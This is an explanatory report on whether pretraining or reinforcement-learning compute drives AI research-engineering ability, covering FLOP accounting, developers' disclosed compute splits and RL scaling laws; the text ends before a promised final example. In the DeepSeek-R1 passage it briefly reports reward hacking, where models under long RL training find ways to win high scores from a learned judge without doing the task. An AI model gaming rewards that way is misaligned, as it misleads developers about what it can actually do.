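# Pretraining or reinforcement learning: which kind of compute produces AI systems that can do research engineering?

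## What are pretraining and reinforcement learning, and how is the compute of each counted?

Developers build a large language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the text in a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Both stages use compute, meaning arithmetic on specialised chips, and a developer with a given number of chips has to decide how to divide chip time between them.

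The decision matters for forecasts of AI progress because some of the tasks that models practise in RL resemble the daily work of AI researchers, such as writing and running experiments, finding bugs and making training code faster. This work is called research engineering. Researchers disagree about which of the two stages has produced models' ability to do it, and about how much that ability would improve with more compute.

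### Pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one quarter gives 1.39. An algorithm then works backwards through the network, computes how much each parameter (an adjustable number, of which large models have billions) contributed to the loss, and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers track progress by the loss on text held back from training. Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that this loss falls along a regular curve as compute grows.

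The result is a base model that can plausibly continue a half-written program. But the loss measures only whether a continuation is likely, and a likely program may still crash.

Developers can also do continued pretraining, which means training an existing base model further on a narrower body of data by the same next-token method. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek took a base model for code and trained it on another 120 billion tokens of mathematical material, mixed with ordinary text and code. Supervised fine-tuning, a short stage that often comes between pretraining and RL, applies next-token training to worked examples of the behaviour the developer wants.

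### One step of reinforcement learning on a coding task

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes an RL system as a loop with three parts. A generator runs the current version of the model, which attempts a task such as fixing a bug that makes a code repository's tests fail. An environment provides the software the model acts in (here an isolated container with the repository, a command line and the tests) and returns a score, called the reward. A trainer uses the scored attempts to update the model's parameters and sends the new parameters back to the generator.

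A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including all its text and tool calls. The generator makes several rollouts, usually 8 or 16, of the same task from the same starting point. It samples tokens at random, so the rollouts differ. One might edit the right file, while another edits the wrong one and never corrects the mistake. The environment runs the tests on each rollout. If 2 of 8 pass, those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.

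Most open systems turn these rewards into a training signal by some variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Every rollout *i* gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the rollout's reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In the example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. The trainer raises the probability of the tokens in passing rollouts and lowers it for those in failing ones, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change any token's probability. Some versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues,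 2025) omits this penalty, as do several large training reports.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its first widely used reasoning model, says that each RL step used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions. For competition programming problems, the reward came from running the model's program against predefined tests. DeepSeek chose not to have a second neural network judge these answers, because a model under long RL training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking.

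If all the rollouts in a group pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so the formula sets every advantage to zero and the model learns nothing from the group. RL therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time. RL also gives less feedback per token than pretraining. In pretraining, every token of text comes with a correct answer, whereas a rollout of 20,000 tokens may receive only a single number as its reward. The trainer then credits the useless commands in a successful rollout along with the fix.

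### Counting the compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research institute that tracks AI training runs, gives the standard rule for counting it. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes twice as many, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count.

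In RL, the model first generates a rollout, which takes only a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training on the rollout then takes a forward and a backward pass, at the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives the general formula: 2 × parameters × tokens sampled, plus 6 × parameters × tokens trained on. If the trainer uses every sampled token exactly once, the total is 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the figure in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

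For example, a developer might pretrain a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and then run 1,000 RL steps structured like DeepSeek-R1's, with rollouts of 20,000 tokens.

| | Pretraining | RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1,000 × 32 × 16 × 20,000 ≈ 10.2 billion |
| FLOP per parameter per token | 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Total FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 8.2 × 10²⁰ |

The RL stage uses 1.4% as much compute as the pretraining stage. Each RL token takes a third more compute than a pretraining token, but there are about a hundred times fewer of them.

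Published RL figures do not all follow this rule, so comparing them takes care. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 10 FLOP per parameter per token, because its reference model also has to process every rollout. The rule also undercounts compute at long contexts, because it ignores most of the work of relating each token to earlier ones. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, this work roughly doubles the compute needed for generation at a context of about 4,000 tokens in DeepSeek's architecture. *Planner-R1* (2025) reports only the FLOP of the update and omits generation, so its figure is lower than the rule would give.

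Omitting generation leaves out a quarter of the total compute for a model that answers in one go, and it can leave out much more for an agent. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks, in which it talks to a simulated customer and calls tools over many turns. The generator processed 2.49 billion tokens and the trainer only 0.108 billion, so generation took 89% of a total of 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The *Planner-R1* convention, which omits generation, would have given about a ninth of that total. Some of the gap in token counts arises because the trainer drops groups with equal rewards, but this cannot be the main cause, since at least 8 of the 20 groups in a batch survived. Most of the gap is probably text that the model read rather than wrote, because the generation count includes everything the model takes in, and an agent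 may have to process its history again at each turn.

### What a FLOP count omits

Outside estimates of RL compute usually multiply the number of steps by the batch size and the average rollout length, so they miss rollouts that the system started but discarded. In one run on coding tasks, Chen and colleagues had the generator launch more rollouts than the trainer needed and discard any that were unfinished or broken once the batch was full, which was 60% of those launched. If the discarded rollouts had run as long as the ones it kept, the run would have used 11 FLOP per parameter per trained token, instead of the 8 counted without them.

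Running the tests adds almost nothing to the FLOP total because ordinary processors do it, but the expensive chips may have to wait. *RollArt* (2025) found that when environments timed out on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source repositories, resetting them took 78% of rollout time. Rollouts also end at different times, so a chip that finishes early sits idle until the slowest is done. *TIDE* (2026) reports that idle and inefficient time makes up 17 to 40% of chip-hours per step, even on mathematics and database queries, where rollouts are shorter than in repository work. Khatri and colleagues reduced the waiting by keeping the generators running while the trainer updates the model, but the rollouts then come partly from outdated parameters.

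Compute counts can also leave out compute spent on a different model. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the total compute behind the small model includes what was used to train the larger model and generate its outputs. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that current policies typically count only the small model's training run.

### Why equal FLOP are not equal cost

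Developers pay for chip-hours, and the number of chip-hours depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a run achieves:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis of two Chinese developers, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL. Utilisation is lower for RL because so much of it is generation. A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

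The appendix of the same article gives a lower utilization range for RL, 0.01 to 0.10. The following estimates for the 10-billion-parameter example assume the chip that Denain and Wu use (peak 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second), a price of $2 an hour and the geometric mean of each range. Pretraining takes about 74,000 chip-hours and costs $147,000. RL takes 2,300 chip-hours with the range in the main text and 7,300 with the range in the appendix. RL therefore uses 1.4% of the FLOP but costs 3% or 10% as much as pretraining, depending on which range is right.

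Direct measurements of utilization are scarce. In the coding run with the dropped rollouts, Chen and colleagues recorded 10.5% on the training chips, but this excludes the chips generating rollouts, of which there were three times as many. In early 2025, Epoch AI judged a figure of around 5% for RL unrealistic, but it was writing about DeepSeek-R1, which was trained on single answers to reasoning problems rather than long sessions in a software environment. For agents, the low figures look believable. A FLOP of RL probably costs between two and seven times as much as a FLOP of pretraining, and the evidence does not support a more exact estimate.

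### Research engineering and how to measure it

Research engineering starts once someone has a question and a rough plan. It covers writing the experiment, running it, working out why it failed, and making the code fast enough to run at scale. Choosing the question is a different skill, as is judging whether an odd result deserves another month of work. The engineering is much easier to train with RL because the feedback is quick. A script runs or crashes, and a speed-up can be timed. It may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking, and automated tests can't settle it.

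Coding benchmarks are the easiest measure to run. SWE-bench Pro uses tests to check a model's changes to real code repositories, and Terminal-Bench consists of tasks done at a command line. Chen and colleagues cite scores of 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 74.6% on Terminal-Bench for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Research code often lacks the clear specifications and ready-made checks that these tasks have.

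Research-engineering test suites more closely resemble the actual work. RE-Bench, by the evaluation organisation METR, gives a model access to chips, starting code and a number to improve, such as a program's running time. It then compares the model's result with that of human experts who had a fixed number of hours.

METR also publishes time horizons, which put models of very different strength on one scale. Its staff time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the model's fitted success rate is 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours fails half the tasks that take people four hours, so its 80% horizon is much shorter.

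All of these scores depend on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, averaged over attempts, and pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model tries three tasks four times each:

- Task A: pass, pass, pass, pass
- Task B: pass, fail, fail, fail
- Task C: fail, fail, fail, fail

Five of the twelve attempts succeed, so pass@1 is 42%. The model solves two of the three tasks at least once, so pass@4 is 67%. If RL makes the model reliable on task B, pass@1 rises to 67% but pass@4 stays the same, because the model can't solve any new tasks. To see a real gain on tasks like C, researchers need many attempts per task; *Reuse your FLOPs* uses 256.

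### Why the two routes are not strict alternatives

Chen and colleagues call RL a major part of what drives the Opus 4.8 scores. They give no figure for its share, and it is unclear what one would mean, because nobody has built a useful coding model from RL alone. Shen and colleagues write that RL on language models is "invariably initialized from a pretrained prior". An untrained network picks tokens more or less at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing any particular 100-token bug fix is 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰, so every rollout fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, could learn from self-play without any human games because a board game offers a few dozen legal moves at a time and every game produces a result.

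A model described as trained by "pure" reinforcement learning may still have been pretrained. DeepSeek used the word for R1-Zero, a sister model of DeepSeek-R1, to mean that the model skipped supervised fine-tuning on human-written reasoning. Its training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters.

A developer who already has a base model and a working RL system therefore wants to know which stage would improve research engineering more if given the next tenfold increase in compute. The benefit of scaling each stage depends on the other, because a stronger base model occasionally solves some of the harder tasks before any RL, and RL needs those successes to learn from.

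## How much compute do developers spend on each?

Until about September 2024, most language models took around 100 times as much compute to pretrain as to post-train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Post-training is everything after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning as well as RL. RL budgets have since grown much faster than pretraining budgets, and may now match them at one or two companies. More precise comparisons are difficult because few developers publish figures, and the published figures mix FLOP, chip-hours and money.

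### From o1 to o3

When OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1, it showed a chart of both models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute. The final version of o3 had ten times as much compute as o1 and came out only four months later. The presenters did not say what kind of compute the chart showed, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, an article from May 2025, concludes that it was almost certainly RL compute. The first version of o1 on the chart scores about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with that little total training would probably do very badly on AIME.

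The chart gives a ratio but no absolute amount. To guess the amount, Epoch AI looked at DeepSeek-R1, whose benchmark scores were close to o1's. Ege Erdil had estimated for Epoch AI that R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 2 trillion generated tokens. He put the cost at about $1 million, or about 20% of the cost of pretraining R1's base model.

DeepSeek's own numbers are much lower. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total is 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million hours on the same type of chip for pretraining the base model, so the R1 work took 5.5% as many hours. The ratio in FLOP was probably lower. If the two RL runs used between 5% and 30% of the chips' peak 16-bit rate, they performed 0.25 to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1 to 5% of the pretraining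 total. Reaching Erdil's figure in the same hours would have required more than 100% of that peak.

Epoch AI also looked at two models with smaller RL stages. Nvidia used 140,000 chip-hours on RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1% of the pretraining compute of the Meta model it started from. Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's RL for Phi-4-reasoning generated about 460 million tokens (90 steps × 64 problems × 8 rollouts × roughly 10,000 tokens) and took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, under 0.01% of pretraining compute. But both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other companies' models (R1 for Nvidia, o3-mini for Microsoft), so these low numbers are a poor guide to how much RL compute o1 or o3 needed.

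Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wrote in a January 2025 essay, which Epoch AI quotes, that all developers were still spending little on RL. He said that increasing spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

### Why a low starting base allows fast growth, and for how long

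A training stage that uses 1% as much compute as pretraining can grow a lot before it noticeably increases the total. In the table, pretraining compute is set to 1 and RL compute increases tenfold at each step.

| RL compute | Pretraining + RL | Growth of the total in that step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 82% |
| 10 | 11.00 | 450% |

Raising RL compute from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute is a hundredfold increase, but it only doubles total compute. The next tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. A developer could therefore fund the hundredfold increase from an ordinary annual increase in its budget, but the next tenfold increase would require a much larger one.

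The early increases in RL compute raise total cost by a larger factor than they raise total FLOP. If a FLOP of RL costs two to seven times as much as a FLOP of pretraining, the same hundredfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total cost by between 3 and 7.5.

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that growth in RL compute might slow within a year or so. Total training compute was growing about 4x a year, while RL compute was growing 10x every few months, if the jump from o1 to o3 was typical. Once RL made up a large part of the total, it could only grow as fast as the total did. For example, if RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, it matches pretraining compute in about ten months. After that, at 4x a year, each further tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Epoch AI added that a shortage of suitable training problems could stop the growth earlier.

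### What developers have said since

Two months after the forecast, xAI released Grok 4. The company's announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), describes the budget only as RL run "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with over ten times as much compute as before. The claim that xAI spent equally on pretraining and RL comes instead from launch coverage such as TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025). Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports xAI's claim that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. If both claims are right and the two models had similar pretraining budgets, Grok 3's RL compute was already about 10% of its pretraining compute.

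"Pretraining scale" could mean several things. If it refers to chip-hours, and RL takes two to seven times as many chip-hours per FLOP, then Grok 4's RL used 14% to 50% as many FLOP as its pretraining. xAI also claims that its training became six times as compute-efficient, and it is unclear whether the tenfold increase includes this gain. The announcement is good evidence that RL had become a major item in xAI's compute budget by mid-2025, but weak evidence for any exact ratio of RL to pretraining compute.

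*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training compute budget of more than 10% of pretraining compute, and attributes the weakness of open models on hard tasks partly to too little post-training compute. If the pretraining figure is DeepSeek-V3's, 10% is 266,000 chip-hours. This is over 50 times the 5,000 hours DeepSeek used to post-train V3 a year earlier, but less than twice the R1 total. The budget covers more than RL, because DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and agentic coding and used their outputs as training data for the final model.

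DeepSeek's pretraining budget has kept growing too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger model, V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the figure for V3. Post-training compute would also have had to triple to keep the same share of total compute.

The Allen Institute for AI is a non-profit that publishes its training data and code. Its paper *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about nine days of post-training for a 32-billion-parameter model and puts the cost of training at $2.75 million. Pretraining accounts for most of the chip-hours, but the institute ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, and testing the intermediate models used a growing share of the compute.

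According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, the code-editor company Cursor said that post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model.

| Model | Compute relative to pretraining | Measured in | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most models before September 2024 | Post-training: about 1% | Compute | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Post-training: 0.2% | Chip-hours | Disclosed |
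| DeepSeek-R1 | RL and data creation: 5.5% | Chip-hours | Disclosed |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | RL: under 1% | FLOP | Estimated by Epoch AI from disclosed chip-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | RL: under 0.01% | FLOP | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | RL: "at pretraining scale" | Not stated | Disclosed without a number; equality is second-hand |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training: over 10% | Cost | Disclosed |
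| Olmo 3 32B | Post-training: about nine days; pretraining took most chip-hours | Days | Disclosed |
| Composer 1.5 | Post-training: over 100% | Compute | Second-hand report of Cursor's statement |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are missing from the table. OpenAI's chart has no absolute amounts, and the dollar amounts in Amodei's essay aren't for a particular model. Epoch AI's two articles from 2025 cite nothing from Google on the split. These developers' models are among the most important for research engineering, but the sources here are not enough to establish the RL share of compute for any recent Claude, GPT or Gemini model.

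The forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain Kimi K2. That is close to DeepSeek-V3's total, but K2 was not a reasoning model, so the estimate doesn't help much in working out how Moonshot divides its compute.

### Did the growth of RL slow down?

Growth in post-training spending must have slowed from tenfold every four months. At that pace, a developer that spent $2 million on post-training in April 2025 would be spending $20 billion on post-training a single model by August 2026. That is more than twice the roughly $9 billion that Epoch AI gives as OpenAI's projected spending on all research and development compute in 2025. DeepSeek, whose starting level is known, clearly did not keep up the pace either. Its post-training budget was 5.5% of the pretraining budget for R1 in January 2025. Tenfold growth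 every four months would have taken it to about 30 times the pretraining budget by December, but the reported figure was "exceeding 10%".

If DeepSeek's RL compute was still only a little above 10% of pretraining, though, its growth can't have slowed for the reason Epoch AI gave, because another tenfold increase would not quite double total compute. A shortage of good environments or of staff time to run the experiments would explain the slowdown better. xAI fits the forecast more closely, since its RL compute reached the scale of pretraining within months of the article. Without a comparable figure for a later model, we don't know whether xAI's RL compute then grew at the same rate as its total budget.

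RL remained the priority for many developers. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe the laboratories as "laser focused" on scaling RL compute, but this is the judgement of industry analysts, who don't give RL's share of the budget. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates that RL compute brings poor returns. It says the data on RL scaling is thin and suggests that developers have become much more efficient at RL since o1 and o3. If so, compute budgets understate how much effective RL training has grown.

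The growth rate that RL compute should converge to is also uncertain. Epoch AI used 4x a year for total training compute in May 2025 and 5x a year for the largest training runs that September. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots Epoch AI's database up to August 2026 and finds that growth is still exponential. But the chart follows the largest run to date, which doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times the compute of GPT-4. At 5x a year, compute would have grown more than 50-fold over that period.

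### GPT-5 and the size of the base model

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a leading model that did not follow the trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it in 2025 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are uncertain. In Epoch AI's account, OpenAI got better returns from post-training a smaller model than from more pretraining. It could not apply the same post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because this would have needed more time, experiments and training tasks than it had, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

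A developer that shrinks its base model raises the RL share even if it spends no more on RL. In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a developer goes from spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on old-style post-training to spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new kind. Post-training rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining, although its budget hasn't changed. Epoch AI expected the fall in total compute to be temporary, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

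The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was spending more on experiments.

### Most research compute goes to something other than the final run

A final training run is the one that produces a released model, including its pretraining and its post-training. Denain and Wu compared the cost of these runs with total spending on research and development compute at three companies:

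| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents for their stock-market listings in January 2026, and each covers a year ending in 2025. OpenAI's figure is an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models the company released one quarter later, because they assumed that companies pay for compute some months before release. They then converted estimated FLOP into dollars.

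MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, which makes up about 40% of the company's estimated training compute. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. The finding that all three companies spent most of the money on something else is more certain than the individual percentages.

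That remainder includes small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never released. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, even when the total includes the chips that served customers. Some of these experiments were presumably about RL, but the spending figures don't list them separately. Suppose RL made up 1% of OpenAI's spending on final runs in 2024, or about $5 million. If a tenth of the other $4.5 billion went to RL experiments and to generating data with RL-trained models, total RL spending was about 90 times the amount spent on RL in the final runs. The remainder also includes pretraining experiments, so the overall ratio of RL to pretraining spending could be higher or lower than the ratio in the final runs.

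DeepSeek's accounts show that estimates of RL compute depend heavily on which training stages are counted. R1-Zero took 101,000 of R1's 147,000 chip-hours, so an estimate that counted only the final R1 run would put RL at 1.5% of pretraining instead of 5.5%. Neither figure includes the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips. For V4, DeepSeek used RL in training each of more than ten specialist models, then trained one final model to match their token probabilities on text that the final model had written. This last stage replaced V3.2's mixed RL stage. An estimate that counted only the last stage would include no RL, although the abilities it transferred came partly from RL.

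The large remainder also weakens the convergence argument. A developer that spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs could double or triple its next RL run by cutting experiments, without buying any chips. It could also rent more chips, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. So growth of 4x a year is not a hard ceiling for any one company. But cutting experiments makes a larger RL run harder to prepare, because such a run needs tested methods and new environments. Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5 is that OpenAI was short of both the time and the experimental compute to prepare one.

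## How does performance grow as reinforcement-learning compute grows?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its training compute. Developers fit it to small runs to predict the performance of larger ones. In RL, performance on a fixed set of tasks seems to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows: it rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems and from runs much smaller than those of the leading developers.

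### The two formulas

Pretraining loss falls as a power law. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model trained from scratch, fits the usual formula to a series of small models:

L(C) = E + k / C^α

C is training compute and L is the loss. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants k and α determine how large the rest is and how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between L and E by the same factor. If α were 0.05, each increase would remove 11% of the remaining gap. Wolfe notes that researchers have confirmed such laws across several orders of magnitude of compute.

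A pass rate can't rise above 100%, so RL needs a formula that levels off. In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues proposed this one:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate on held-out tasks after RL compute C.
- R₀ is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀.
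- B sets how steep the rise is. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times at B = 1 and 9 times at B = 2.

The constants hold for one base model and one set of training tasks. In this illustrative example, R₀ is 0.2 and A is 0.6:

| Compute relative to C_mid | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
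| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With B = 1, the tenfold step after C_mid adds 0.16 to the pass rate, and the one after that adds only 0.03.

Well above C_mid, the gap between the S-curve and its ceiling also follows a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute then shrinks that gap by a factor of 10^B, or about 80 at B = 1.9, a typical value in the study. The comparison with pretraining is loose because loss and pass rate are different measures. But it shows why a developer can keep pretraining through many tenfold increases in compute, whereas RL on a fixed set of tasks achieves nearly all of its possible gain within one or two.

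### A run of 100,000 chip-hours

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of Nvidia GB200 chip time in their experiments. Most runs started from an 8-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning. They held out 1,000 problems from a public set of 53,000 in mathematics and trained the model repeatedly on the rest. Every 100 training steps, they had the model attempt each held-out problem 16 times and recorded the average pass rate.

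To fit the curve, they usually dropped the first 1,500 chip-hours, when the model went through the problems about once and the pass rate rose almost in a straight line. They then tried many combinations of A and C_mid, found the best B for each, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. Three repeats of the same run gave values of A within 0.015 of each other, so they treated differences in A of less than 0.02 as noise.

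The researchers first compared design choices one at a time in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours. They combined the best ones into a recipe named ScaleRL and checked it with runs of 16,000 chip-hours that each reversed one choice. Finally, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000, and the pass rates in the second half stayed close to the prediction.

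A power law would have failed this test. When the researchers fitted one to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 chip-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, although the run was levelling off near 0.65. When they started the fit at 5,000 chip-hours instead, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

Still, doubling the compute was an easier test than it sounds. According to the fitted constants, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 chip-hours and 98% by 100,000. That left a rise of 0.03 or less to predict. In the 16,000-hour runs, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 8,000 hours, by which time the standard recipe had made about 90% of its gain. So the study shows that a team can forecast the end of a run once the curve has started to flatten, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can predict the ceiling from the steep part.

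### What raises the ceiling and what only saves compute

In the first stage, two technical choices clearly raised the ceiling, A. The first was using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The generator and the trainer run different software, so at lower precision they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these errors disturb the updates. The second was the loss function, the rule that turns rollouts into updates. GRPO-style rules ignore some tokens whose probability has changed too much since the generator produced them. CISPO, a rule from MiniMax, limits the weight of those tokens but still includes them in the update, and it reached a much higher ceiling.

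These gains aren't additive. When the researchers reversed one choice at a time in the full recipe, nearly all the variants ended within 0.02 of the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. For instance, going back to the older loss function lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The fixes probably address overlapping problems, so each matters less once the others are in place. On a larger model, though, the precision fix still helped by itself.

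Other choices, such as how to average the loss over tokens and how to normalise advantages, mostly affected efficiency. The evidence on keeping the generators running during updates is less consistent. Khatri and colleagues class it as an efficiency measure in the paper's abstract and in their slides for a 2026 conference, but they say in an appendix that it also raises the ceiling. Part of its benefit comes from reducing the time chips spend waiting, which counts as compute because the compute axis is in chip-hours.

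Making the whole run bigger in some way changed the ceiling most. The last column below follows from the fitted constants.

| Run | Ceiling A | Chip-hours to half the gain | Chip-hours to 90% of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard recipe | 0.610 | 2,542 | 8,000 |
| Same, rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 36,000 |
| Same, 2,048 rollouts per step instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 40,000 |
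| Llama 4 Scout, 17 billion active parameters | 0.710 | 4,242 | 16,000 |
| 8-billion-parameter model on maths and code, maths score | 0.595 | 2,896 | 8,500 |
| Same run, code score | 0.615 | 1,675 | 12,600 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches raise the performance ceiling, but the model takes four to five times as long to get near it. A team that compared the settings after 5,000 chip-hours would choose the ones with the lower ceiling. Changing the number of rollouts per problem made little difference when the total per step was held fixed.

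The larger model, Scout, had the highest performance ceiling, and it passed the small model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. That figure leaves out Scout's extra pretraining. A scaling law that covers both pretraining and RL, such as the one Shen and colleagues fit, has to include that pretraining.

The mixed run is the only one in the study with a coding curve. The code score rises more gradually than the maths score, with a B of 1.09 for code and 2.05 for maths. The fitted curves imply that the maths score would reach 99% of its total gain after about 27,000 chip-hours and the code score after about 113,000. If that pattern is general, RL on code would keep improving performance for longer than RL on maths. But this was one run on self-contained programming problems, which are much simpler than work in a repository.

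Recipes also differ in how long they can run before training becomes unstable. A standard GRPO setup became unstable after 6,000 chip-hours, as more rollouts hit the length limit before finishing. At the standard batch size, performance usually collapsed once 10 to 15% of rollouts hit the limit. A developer with a large budget is therefore better off with a recipe that learns slowly than with one that breaks down early.

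Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) points out that the study did not vary the training data, gives little guidance on choosing a base model, and leaves out very long tasks. The article treats RL scaling laws mainly as a way to decide which algorithm is worth a long run. Developers rely on pretraining scaling laws for more, using them to configure a run that is too expensive to try out first.

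### Runs that stop before the plateau

Many runs end while the pass rate is still climbing. Researchers then often use a log-linear law, in which each tenfold step in compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here b is the gain per tenfold step and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. The law works because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight on a logarithmic axis, which is also why it can't be used to find the ceiling. The next example, again illustrative, compares the S-curve from the first example (B = 1) with an S-curve whose ceiling is 1.0 and with a straight line. Compute is in units of the first curve's C_mid.

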